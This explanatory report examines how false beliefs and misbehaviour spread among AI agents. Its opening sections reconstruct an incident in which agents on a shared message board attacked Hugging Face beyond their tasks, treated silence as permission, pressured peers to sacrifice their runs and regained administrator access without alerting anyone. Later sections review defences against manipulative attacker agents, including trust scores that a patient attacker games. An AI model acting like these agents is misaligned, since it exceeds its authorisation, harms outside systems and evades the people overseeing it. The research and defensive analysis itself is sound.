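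Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it was "outside intended scope", then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The evidence that this recognition was common is fairly thin, because the search for it covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried.

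Some agents took silence on the board as permission. One had obtained credentials for a cloud service and noted that nobody on the board had prohibited their use outside Hugging Face. Another proposed a risky step, gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied.

Agents also sometimes used the board to restrain one another. One asked the others for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A peer vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent dropped it. The agent that objected had the same name as the one that had found the first way into Hugging Face. Another agent judged the attack malicious and took no part in it.

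### Pressure on reluctant agents

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of completing its task. The coordinating agent appointed recruiters, who looked for volunteers with little budget left. After one volunteer's run ended abruptly during such a test, other agents, who could see the result, warned the whole board within about ten minutes not to repeat it.

Another recruit promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. A peer replied that the recruit was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, argued that the result would save "hundreds", and asked it to "please honor commit". The recruit reasoned that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but it decided to keep its promise for the sake of "continuity and fairness". Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it followed through.

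A third agent had a very large budget left when others told it to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". It agreed, reasoning that its prospects were perhaps "already near zero". Its prospects looked poor only because of the false belief about the scorer. An agent that had seen its flag could have submitted it and passed, so it was giving up much more than it or its recruiters realised.

Agents also urged one another on during the attack. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, recognised that its task did not allow this, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of four patterns of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the incident.

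Some of the agents may have been following what they took to be instructions, even though these exchanges look like social pressure. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, and an agent with that training might treat an assignment from a stranger on the board as a legitimate order. It could then comply without changing its mind about whether the action was right.

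### Contagion or common causes

Similar behaviour in many agents isn't proof that they influenced one another. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox on the board, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a different agent had the same idea, and its written reasoning suggests that it thought it was starting a new convention. Later still, a third agent looked at an existing mailbox, reasoned that it would use "this new convention", and made its own. Agents had therefore invented the mailbox at least twice before the first clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found. Counting the mailboxes would not have shown which agents invented the idea and which copied it.

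As messages multiplied, the agent that founded the board wrongly concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising that its own message had prompted them.

The agents had much in common before any of them wrote a message. Nearly all ran the same model, so they were likely to reason alike and find the same ideas attractive. They had similar instructions and could read the same paper. Most were also stuck on similar problems. According to OpenAI's records, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

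Training may have been another common cause. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI also found that during training, agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate without permission, and that training had reinforced this behaviour.

Events after OpenAI erased an earlier message board support this explanation. Agents had built that board in May, and OpenAI wiped it on 6 July when it replaced the package store. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had started two new boards by the end of the next day. The founder of the larger one did not know about the other. The erased messages cannot have given these agents the idea, but the research model had trained while the old board existed. The habit may have survived in the model's weights, which would not change when messages were deleted or agents started with empty contexts.

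Common causes explain the timing of the attack less well. All 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, and most turned to Hugging Face only after another agent had shown that an attack could work. However, that agent's post gave them a method as well as an example, and an isolated agent might have used the same method if it had found it in a document. On 11 July, the post could therefore have spread mainly an opportunity, which agents with the same goal took in the same way.

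Agents could also influence others much later through material they left behind. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running a different internal model found files from the earlier activity in the package store and used them to regain administrator access. This is clearer evidence of influence between agents, because the later agents relied on something the earlier ones had made, and it happened without conversation or group pressure.

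Wijk and colleagues' data can't be used to measure how much the board changed agents' behaviour overall. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and chose most of them by searching for text from the board, so nearly every agent in the set had used it. This selection worked well for reconstructing the attack, and the investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set. But measuring the board's effect would also require knowing how often agents with the same model and the same impossible tasks tried to break into outside systems without ever finding the board.

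OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part in the board. This doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because a longer run gives an agent more time both to come across the board and to become stuck and look for shortcuts.

Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt, so outsiders also don't know exactly what the agents were told to do. The prompt's wording could have made all the agents more persistent, or more worried about the scorer, before they read anything another agent had written.

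The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for their analysis, and its reports ran to well over a thousand pages. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They also worry that it exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, which would make the incident look more like contagion than it was. Cotra told Axios that the team did not believe the model had deceived them but could not rule it out (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*).

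The order of events helps show who influenced whom, but the transcripts did not record when each action took place. The investigators estimated the times from clues such as clock readings in an agent's output. Where they could test this method, it was typically off by about 12 seconds, but a few estimates near the ends of transcripts or in sparse stretches could be off by hours. The estimates are accurate enough to show that participation rose rapidly, but not always to show which of two agents acted first.

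Most plausibly, shared training and impossible tasks made many agents willing to cheat, while the board affected where they directed their effort and gave them the means to go further. The best evidence that agents influenced one another comes from exchanges in which an agent read a message and then changed its plan, such as the handover of notes and the veto of the email. Even in these cases, an agent's written reasoning may not give the real cause of its choice. A controlled test could give identical agents the same information about Hugging Face, sometimes as a peer's message and sometimes as a search result, and separately vary whether they see that other agents have joined.

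### When people are the common cause

An idea's popularity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, is by itself weak evidence that the agents persuaded one another, because people set up the agents and can tell them what to write. If hundreds of agents begin posting about the same idea, they may have picked it up from one another, or their owners may have followed the same fashion. The posts look the same in either case, so to tell which happened, a researcher would need to know what each owner had asked for and what each agent had read before it posted.

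People can also mislead many agents at once without the agents communicating. In 2026, AI assistants recommended a wristband that did not exist. Assistants that search the web can all repeat the same false page, so their agreement would not show that they passed the claim to one another. Yu and colleagues' agents also seemed to get most of their false beliefs from web articles rather than from one another. Such a case becomes belief contagion only when one assistant's answer ends up in text that another assistant reads and believes.

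## Tests of designs meant to limit cascades

A company that runs a group of agents decides what they read from one another, how much weight they give each peer, which models they run and which claims they store. It may also train the models itself. Any of these choices can slow the spread of a false belief, but many also make it harder for one correct agent to persuade the rest.

### Why a filter for bad influence is hard to build

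An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' answers does harm exactly when its first answer was right. A filter that blocks only harmful changes would therefore have to distinguish right first answers from wrong ones. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) tested how well such a filter could work using only signals from the agent itself, such as its stated confidence or its internal activity.

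The agents ran open-weight models and answered multiple-choice questions. Hu scored each signal by how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The best signals scored between 64% and 89%, depending on the model and the test, and scores did not improve with model size beyond about 7 billion parameters. One filter caught about 95% of harmful changes, but only by blocking most of the beneficial ones. A classifier that read the agents' written reasons for switching did no better than guessing.

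Hu also altered the models' internal activity along the direction associated with being right. This changed how often the agents switched answers, but harmful and beneficial switches rose and fell together.

Groups of agents usually failed to recover from errors that most members shared. On a test of common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached the right consensus at least 71% of the time, while those that started mostly wrong did so at most 32% of the time. Increasing the group size from 6 to 24 agents made no difference. Hu calculates that a filter would have to rank answers correctly about 96% of the time to prevent this.

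The agents saw how many peers had chosen an answer and sometimes how confident those peers were, but they saw no arguments. Hu's limit doesn't apply to information that the agent lacks, which a filter could get from a document, a test result or a peer's track record. Hu's formula also counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as beneficial, so a filter may lose fewer real corrections than the results suggest.

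### Keeping answers independent

The simplest way to keep agents from misleading one another is to collect their answers before they talk, as Banerjee proposed for diners. Choi and colleagues found that voting on the agents' first answers worked about as well as debate, or better. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) reports a similar result for optimisation. When agents looked for a short route through 100 points, those that refined one another's solutions produced routes 5% to 7% longer than the best of several independent attempts.

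Picking the best attempt requires a way to score attempts. Anyone can score a route by measuring its length, but scoring a sales figure requires looking at the chart. Independent voting also keeps agents from using evidence that only one of them has. This is a serious drawback in problems like Yan and colleagues' stories, where no agent could find the answer alone.

Developers can hide some of the cues that make agents defer, even when the agents have to talk. Qu and colleagues gave a title such as "team leader" to one of six peers who disagreed with one another. Agents then abandoned 20.6% of their right answers, up from 15.6% without the title, and corrected 30.4% of their wrong ones, down from 32.7%. Removing such a title therefore helps agents both keep right answers and correct wrong ones, at least when the title is unrelated to who is likely to be right. As the number of titled peers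 rose from one to five, agents switched to those peers' answer more often, by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong.

*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) removed the cues that showed who had written each response. This generally reduced switches from right to wrong answers more than switches from wrong to right. Hiding peers' confidence did nothing to prevent shared errors in Hu's groups. Apparent agreement mattered more, as agents made harmful changes about 2.2 times as often when all the peers gave the same wrong answer as when the peers were divided. A system therefore does avoidable damage when it presents six copies of one opinion to an agent as six separate opinions.

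Developers can also put rules for independent thinking into the prompts. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues tested such rules in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), using groups of 25 agents that discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or left-wing versus right-wing politics for ten rounds. Each agent ran on a model with 7 to 8 billion parameters and had a role, such as nurse or accountant, and an assigned starting stance. The researchers also ran each group's agents alone, with each agent rereading only its own earlier text.

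The variance of agents' stances, a measure of how widely they were spread, fell by 44% when agents worked alone and by 70% to 86% in groups, depending on the network. Without the solo control, the whole drop in groups would have seemed to come from discussion, though part of it happens anyway. In 53 of 108 group runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side.

The researchers then tried three sets of rules:

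- Each agent kept a private answer that its peers couldn't see, and the software told it how far to rely on its own view.
- The software removed names, merged near-identical messages and brought back arguments for a side that had almost disappeared. Each agent answered twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, and its stance moved only if both answers moved the same way.
- Each agent began with an observation from its own role and could not give agreement as a reason.

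Without these rules, groups lost half of the variance in their stances after 2.8 rounds on average. With them, the stances that agents expressed to one another took 3.6 to 4.0 rounds to lose half of their variance. The second set of rules worked best. Only 5 of its 108 runs ended in consensus or with no agents left on one side, but 91 had lost at least half of their variance by round ten.

That second set needs at least two answers from every agent in each round. It also makes agents harder to persuade in general. Because the questions had no right answers, the experiment can't show how many useful changes of mind this resistance prevented. The model that scored the final stances also helped decide which changes to accept, so the measured benefit may be somewhat too large.

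### Giving unreliable peers less weight

Another approach lets agents talk but reduces the influence of those that are often wrong. Abedini and colleagues tested it in March 2026, using the Friedkin–Johnsen model to work out when a single agent can take over a group. idw's press release about the study, *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), describes the kind of attack they had in mind. Agents from several companies work together, and one company sets up its agent to steer the group's decision by persistently arguing for its position, without hacking the other agents.

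In their version of the model, an agent's belief b_i is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. The agent updates it by

b_i(t+1) = γ_i · s_i + (1 − γ_i) · [α_i · b_i(t) + (1 − α_i) · Σ_j w_ij · b_j(t)]

As in the earlier version, γ_i is the weight on the agent's first belief, s_i, and w_ij is the weight on peer j. The new number, α_i, is the weight on the agent's current belief.

The agents, who never saw this formula, answered 200 multiple-choice questions, half on common sense and half on choosing a software tool. They discussed each question for ten rounds and reported a probability for each option in every round. The researchers then found the values of γ, α and w that made the formula best match the reported beliefs. With six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B, the formula explained 85% to 98% of the variation. When fitted only to rounds 0 to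 7, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10.

This result looks much better than the failed forecasts of Yazici and colleagues, who predicted a group's final position from weights they had written into the prompts. But the test was easier, because Abedini and colleagues chose the weights after seeing most of the discussion. Beliefs also tend to settle within ten rounds, so predicting no change after round 7 might have done well too.

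The researchers told one of six agents to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer and rebut its peers. Using only questions the group had got entirely right without an attacker, they counted how many of the other agents started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. This happened to 65% of agents when the attacker was the hub of a star network, 33% when every agent read every other, and 24% when the attacker was one of the outer agents in a star.

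The formula explains this order. Suppose each ordinary agent settles at half its own first belief plus half the average belief of the agents it reads. The attacker always gives its answer probability 1, and the others start by giving that answer probability 0. If the attacker is the hub, the outer agents read only the attacker and end at 0.50. If everyone reads everyone, the other five agents end at 0.17. If the attacker is an outer agent, the hub ends at 0.13 and the other outer agents at 0.06.

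Doubling the group to 12 agents lowers the 0.17 to 0.08 but leaves the 0.50 unchanged, because each outer agent still hears only the attacker. The experiments partly agreed, since growing the groups from four to eight agents generally reduced the attacker's success, but helped less when the attacker was the hub. Prompts that made ordinary agents more stubborn and more persuasive also helped most models. Abedini and colleagues warn that stubbornness makes it harder for a group to agree and gives extra influence to stubborn agents that are wrong.

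One proposed defence gives each agent a trust score. The system's owner bases the score on questions with known answers, checking the answer each agent gives before it reads its peers' messages. The software then shows the score next to the agent's messages and tells the agents reading them to follow the most trusted agents instead of the majority. In the warm-up version, ten questions permanently set each score to the square of the agent's accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right receives 0.64. In the updating version, all agents start at 0.5, and the owner revises the scores using a random 20% of later questions.

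The table shows the share of ordinary agents that the attacker misled. The "patient" attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and misleads its peers only afterwards.

| Model | No defence | Updating | Warm-up | Warm-up, patient attacker | Both, patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
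| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The defence works well against an attacker that is wrong from the start, although MiniMax did slightly worse with updating alone. A patient attacker exploits the warm-up version by earning trust first, because the agents are instructed to follow whoever has earned it. Adding updates undoes much of this damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence.

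The defence also needs questions with known answers that resemble the real ones. A single score per agent can't show when a generally weak agent is right about a particular chart. The attack measure counts only agents that began with the right answer, so it would miss those that began with a wrong answer and ignored a valid correction from a distrusted peer. Jamshidi's defence also gave unreliable agents less weight, but most of its benefit came from checking claims against an outside source.

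### Mixing models

Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for failures caused by weaknesses that agents share because they are built on similar models. A natural remedy is to use models from different companies, and some evidence supports it. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two agents with different models and personas did better than 16 identical ones in both votes and debates.

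Different companies' models still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their designs and makers differed. If this continues, mixing models will protect groups less as the models improve. But the overlap depends on the task. In *The Interaction Tax*, scores from Claude, GPT and Gemini models rose and fell together on the route problem but moved in opposite directions on a molecule-design task.

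Mixing models can also bring in weaker agents. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested teams of ten agents, five from each of two small models. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team did worse than the better of the two models on its own. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, Qwen and Llama agents debating each other reached 33.7% accuracy, while Qwen agents alone reached 58.8%. Hu's mixed groups also scored below their best member.

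A simple calculation shows how both kinds of result can occur. Suppose three copies of a model are right 80% of the time and always make the same errors. Replacing two of them with different models, whose errors are independent, raises the accuracy of a majority vote to 82.6% if the new models are right 70% of the time, but lowers it to 74.4% if they are right 60% of the time. The replacement helps only if the new models are right more than about 67% of the time. Mixed teams will therefore tend to do better in studies that compare them with copies of an average model, but may not in studies that compare them with the best single model.

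In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote and reviewed code, scored job applicants or reviewed scientific papers over five rounds. In the coding task, review reduced security flaws by up to half overall. But among programs that the reviewers rated ready to use, some kinds of flaw, including unsafe redirection of web addresses, became more common from round to round. Several models had the same blind spots, which persisted in teams that mixed models.

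In the hiring task, the researchers gave one of four evaluators biased instructions for two rounds and then removed those instructions. The other evaluators had picked up the bias and kept it, even when each evaluator used a different model. The invented claims in Yu and colleagues' groups also persisted after their source was gone.

Ganesh and colleagues also report that reviewers' scores converged and changed less over time. This is weaker evidence of a problem than the recurring flaws and the persistent bias, because reviewers of a program that improves each round should come to agree, and their scores should eventually stop changing.

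### Training agents to resist and to accept persuasion

Hu's agents never saw arguments, but a developer who can train a model may be able to change how it judges them. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compared three kinds of training. Models trained only to resist persuasion became better at rejecting bad arguments but largely lost the ability to accept good ones. Models trained only to accept it had the opposite problem. Models trained to do both did best overall on a test with equal numbers of good and bad attempts at persuasion.

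Balanced training also helped a team that paired Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.1 8B. The team's accuracy had depended on which model spoke first, and one-sided training did not solve this. After balanced training, the team did well in either order. Training data from 7B and 8B models was enough to improve the 70B model, which keeps the cost down.

Xu and colleagues' Llama model showed the same danger. It often abandoned right answers that the group shared until its training also included good advice. A model trained only to resist its peers may learn to do the opposite of what they say, so its answers still depend on theirs as much as before.

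Later work studies peers with a history rather than single arguments. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) trains models on questions that come with the peers' earlier answers, and scores resistance and usefulness separately. It compares prompting, training on worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good answers. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach models which peers are reliable. A model trained this way would itself estimate the trust that the system owner assigns in Abedini and colleagues' design, so a patient attacker might fool it in the same way.

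The proportion of good and bad persuasion in training probably matters too. An even split is a reasonable starting point, but an agent working with competent colleagues will mostly get good advice, and one on an open network may not.

### Recording where a belief came from

Bara proved that agents that see only the reports have no general method for telling repetition from confirmation. A record of where each claim came from and who passed it on supplies the missing information. Li and colleagues propose a system that keeps such a record and uses it to control every change in what an agent treats as true.

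In their proposal, a language model turns an incoming message into a suggested update with links to its evidence. Separate software traces each source to its origin, and counts several sources with one origin as one. It then accepts the update, reduces it, holds it for checking or rejects it, and logs the decision. The largest change it allows is

B = η · Q · (1 − u) · (1 − r)

where Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty about the claim and r measures signs of pressure in the message, such as urgency or repetition without support. The constant η sets the scale.

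If η is 1, a well-documented correction with Q = 0.9, u = 0.2 and r = 0 can move a belief by up to 0.72, while an insistent message with Q = 0.3, u = 0.2 and r = 0.5 can move it by at most 0.12. Seven such insistent messages could still move it by a total of 0.84, so the software also compares the total change with the total evidence.

Li and colleagues tested a prototype in two ways. The first test used 1,013 deceptive requests with text and images, and as many harmless ones. Without protection, a Qwen model gave unsafe responses to 67.9% of the deceptive requests. The prototype reduced this to 8.2% and blocked 2.5% of the harmless requests. A simpler check by a language model reduced it to 3.7% but blocked 25.1% of the harmless requests. When the researchers adjusted the prototype to reduce unsafe responses to 1.8%, it blocked 18.7% of the harmless requests they had set aside for testing.

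The second test is closer to belief contagion. Over four rounds, a GPT-4o-mini agent received false updates that relied on copied sources, repeated persuasion or a series of small changes, and valid updates, including corrections. On its own, the agent accepted 74 of 240 false updates. A list of approved sources reduced this to 24, and the full prototype reduced it to none. The prototype also let through all 219 valid updates that the agent had approved. Without its checks for shared origins and accumulated change, the prototype accepted 74 false updates, the same number as the agent alone.

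The result is excellent, but the attacks were exactly the kinds the prototype's checks look for, and the records of origin were accurate. Li and colleagues leave forged records and corrupted registries to future work. Each test also involved a single agent, and the part of the proposal that would reduce the influence of a group whose agreement comes from few sources remains a design. The closest evidence from live teams comes from Xie and colleagues' claim tracking, which kept a planted error out of at least 89% of final outputs.

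### Whether the network's shape matters

Changing who reads whom is easy, but results differ on how much it helps. In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, an attacker at the hub of a star network misled almost three times as many agents as one at the edge. Cascades in Jamshidi's study were more than twice as large in a network with a few highly connected agents as in a ring. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's study, a weather forecast spread much further in a clustered network than in a random one.

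Yu and colleagues, however, found that the network's shape made little difference to how many agents finally accepted an invented claim. In Savcisens and colleagues' groups, the network's shape changed the size of some effects but never their direction. Fadel and colleagues found that opinions varied least when every agent read every other, but those agents each read 24 peers, compared with about six in the sparser networks. The two sparser networks differed in structure but much less in number of links, and the final variety of opinion did not clearly differ between them.

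Part of the conflict comes from what the studies compare. Abedini and colleagues found their largest difference between two positions in the same star network. The difference was much smaller between an attacker at the edge of a star (24%) and one in a fully connected group (33%). Xie and colleagues also found their largest differences when they moved an error from a worker to the central agent. The source's position seems to matter more than the overall pattern of links.

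In averaging models, agents reach agreement faster when they have more links. If an experiment stops after a few rounds, a design that only slows the spread of a belief can therefore appear to limit how far it eventually spreads.

The type of claim best explains Banerjee and Moghaddas's result. Their forecast was moderately plausible and needed several endorsers, so how far it spread could depend on the network.

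The shared web is the most likely explanation for Yu and colleagues' result, because their agents accepted about as many claims with web search alone as when they could also exchange messages. It can't explain the other weak effects, because the agents in the studies by Savcisens and colleagues and by Fadel and colleagues had no shared web. A direct test would give the same agents the same claim and separately vary the links between agents, the source's position and access to a shared record. Until someone runs that test, developers have better reason to protect central agents and shared records than to rearrange the links between ordinary agents.

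### Errors blocked and corrections lost

Few trials measured both the harm that a design prevents and the good influence that it blocks. The table shows results from trials that did:

| Design | Errors | Valid corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one peer's title (Qu and colleagues) | Right answers lost fell from 20.6% to 15.6% | Wrong answers corrected rose from 30.4% to 32.7% |
| Asking agents to reflect and revise (Qu and colleagues) | Right answers lost fell from 63.9% to 41.2% | Wrong answers corrected fell from 52.7% to 33.4% |
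| Filtering by the agent's own signals (Hu) | About 95% of harmful changes blocked | Most beneficial changes blocked |
| Checking sources and past updates (Li and colleagues) | False updates accepted fell from 74 to 0 of 240 | 0 of 219 valid updates lost |

The two designs with no visible drawback removed a misleading cue or added information about sources. Reflection, which did neither, reduced harmful changes by 36% and corrections by 37%, mostly because agents went back to their first answers. Asking agents to reason step by step also lowered both, as did Hao and colleagues' attempt to make agents less likely to adopt a peer's answer. The studies of anonymous debate and balanced training also measured both harmful changes and corrections, and found more favourable results than those for reflection.

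Other trials measured only partly, or not at all, whether their designs also suppressed true claims and valid corrections. Yu and colleagues' broadcast correction cut acceptance of false claims by about two thirds, but they did not test such a notice on true ones. Xie and colleagues checked whether outputs remained usable, which would reveal heavy over-blocking but not the loss of a single valid correction. Vaid's early warnings reduced cheating and the reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but agents in those trials already knew the rule, so there were no valid corrections to lose.

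Even a trial that measures both the right answers a design saves and the corrections it prevents can't show whether the design is worth using, because that depends on how often peers are wrong. Qu and colleagues' reflection prompt saved about 23 right answers per 100 cases where an agent was right and all six peers were wrong, but it prevented about 19 corrections per 100 cases where the agent was wrong and all six peers were right.

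If seven agents are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, one wrong agent will face six right peers about 69 times as often as one right agent faces six wrong peers. At the measured rates, the reflection prompt would prevent about 59 corrections for every right answer it preserved. But if an attacker writes all six peers' messages and always promotes a wrong answer, there are no corrections to prevent, so the prompt is worth using.
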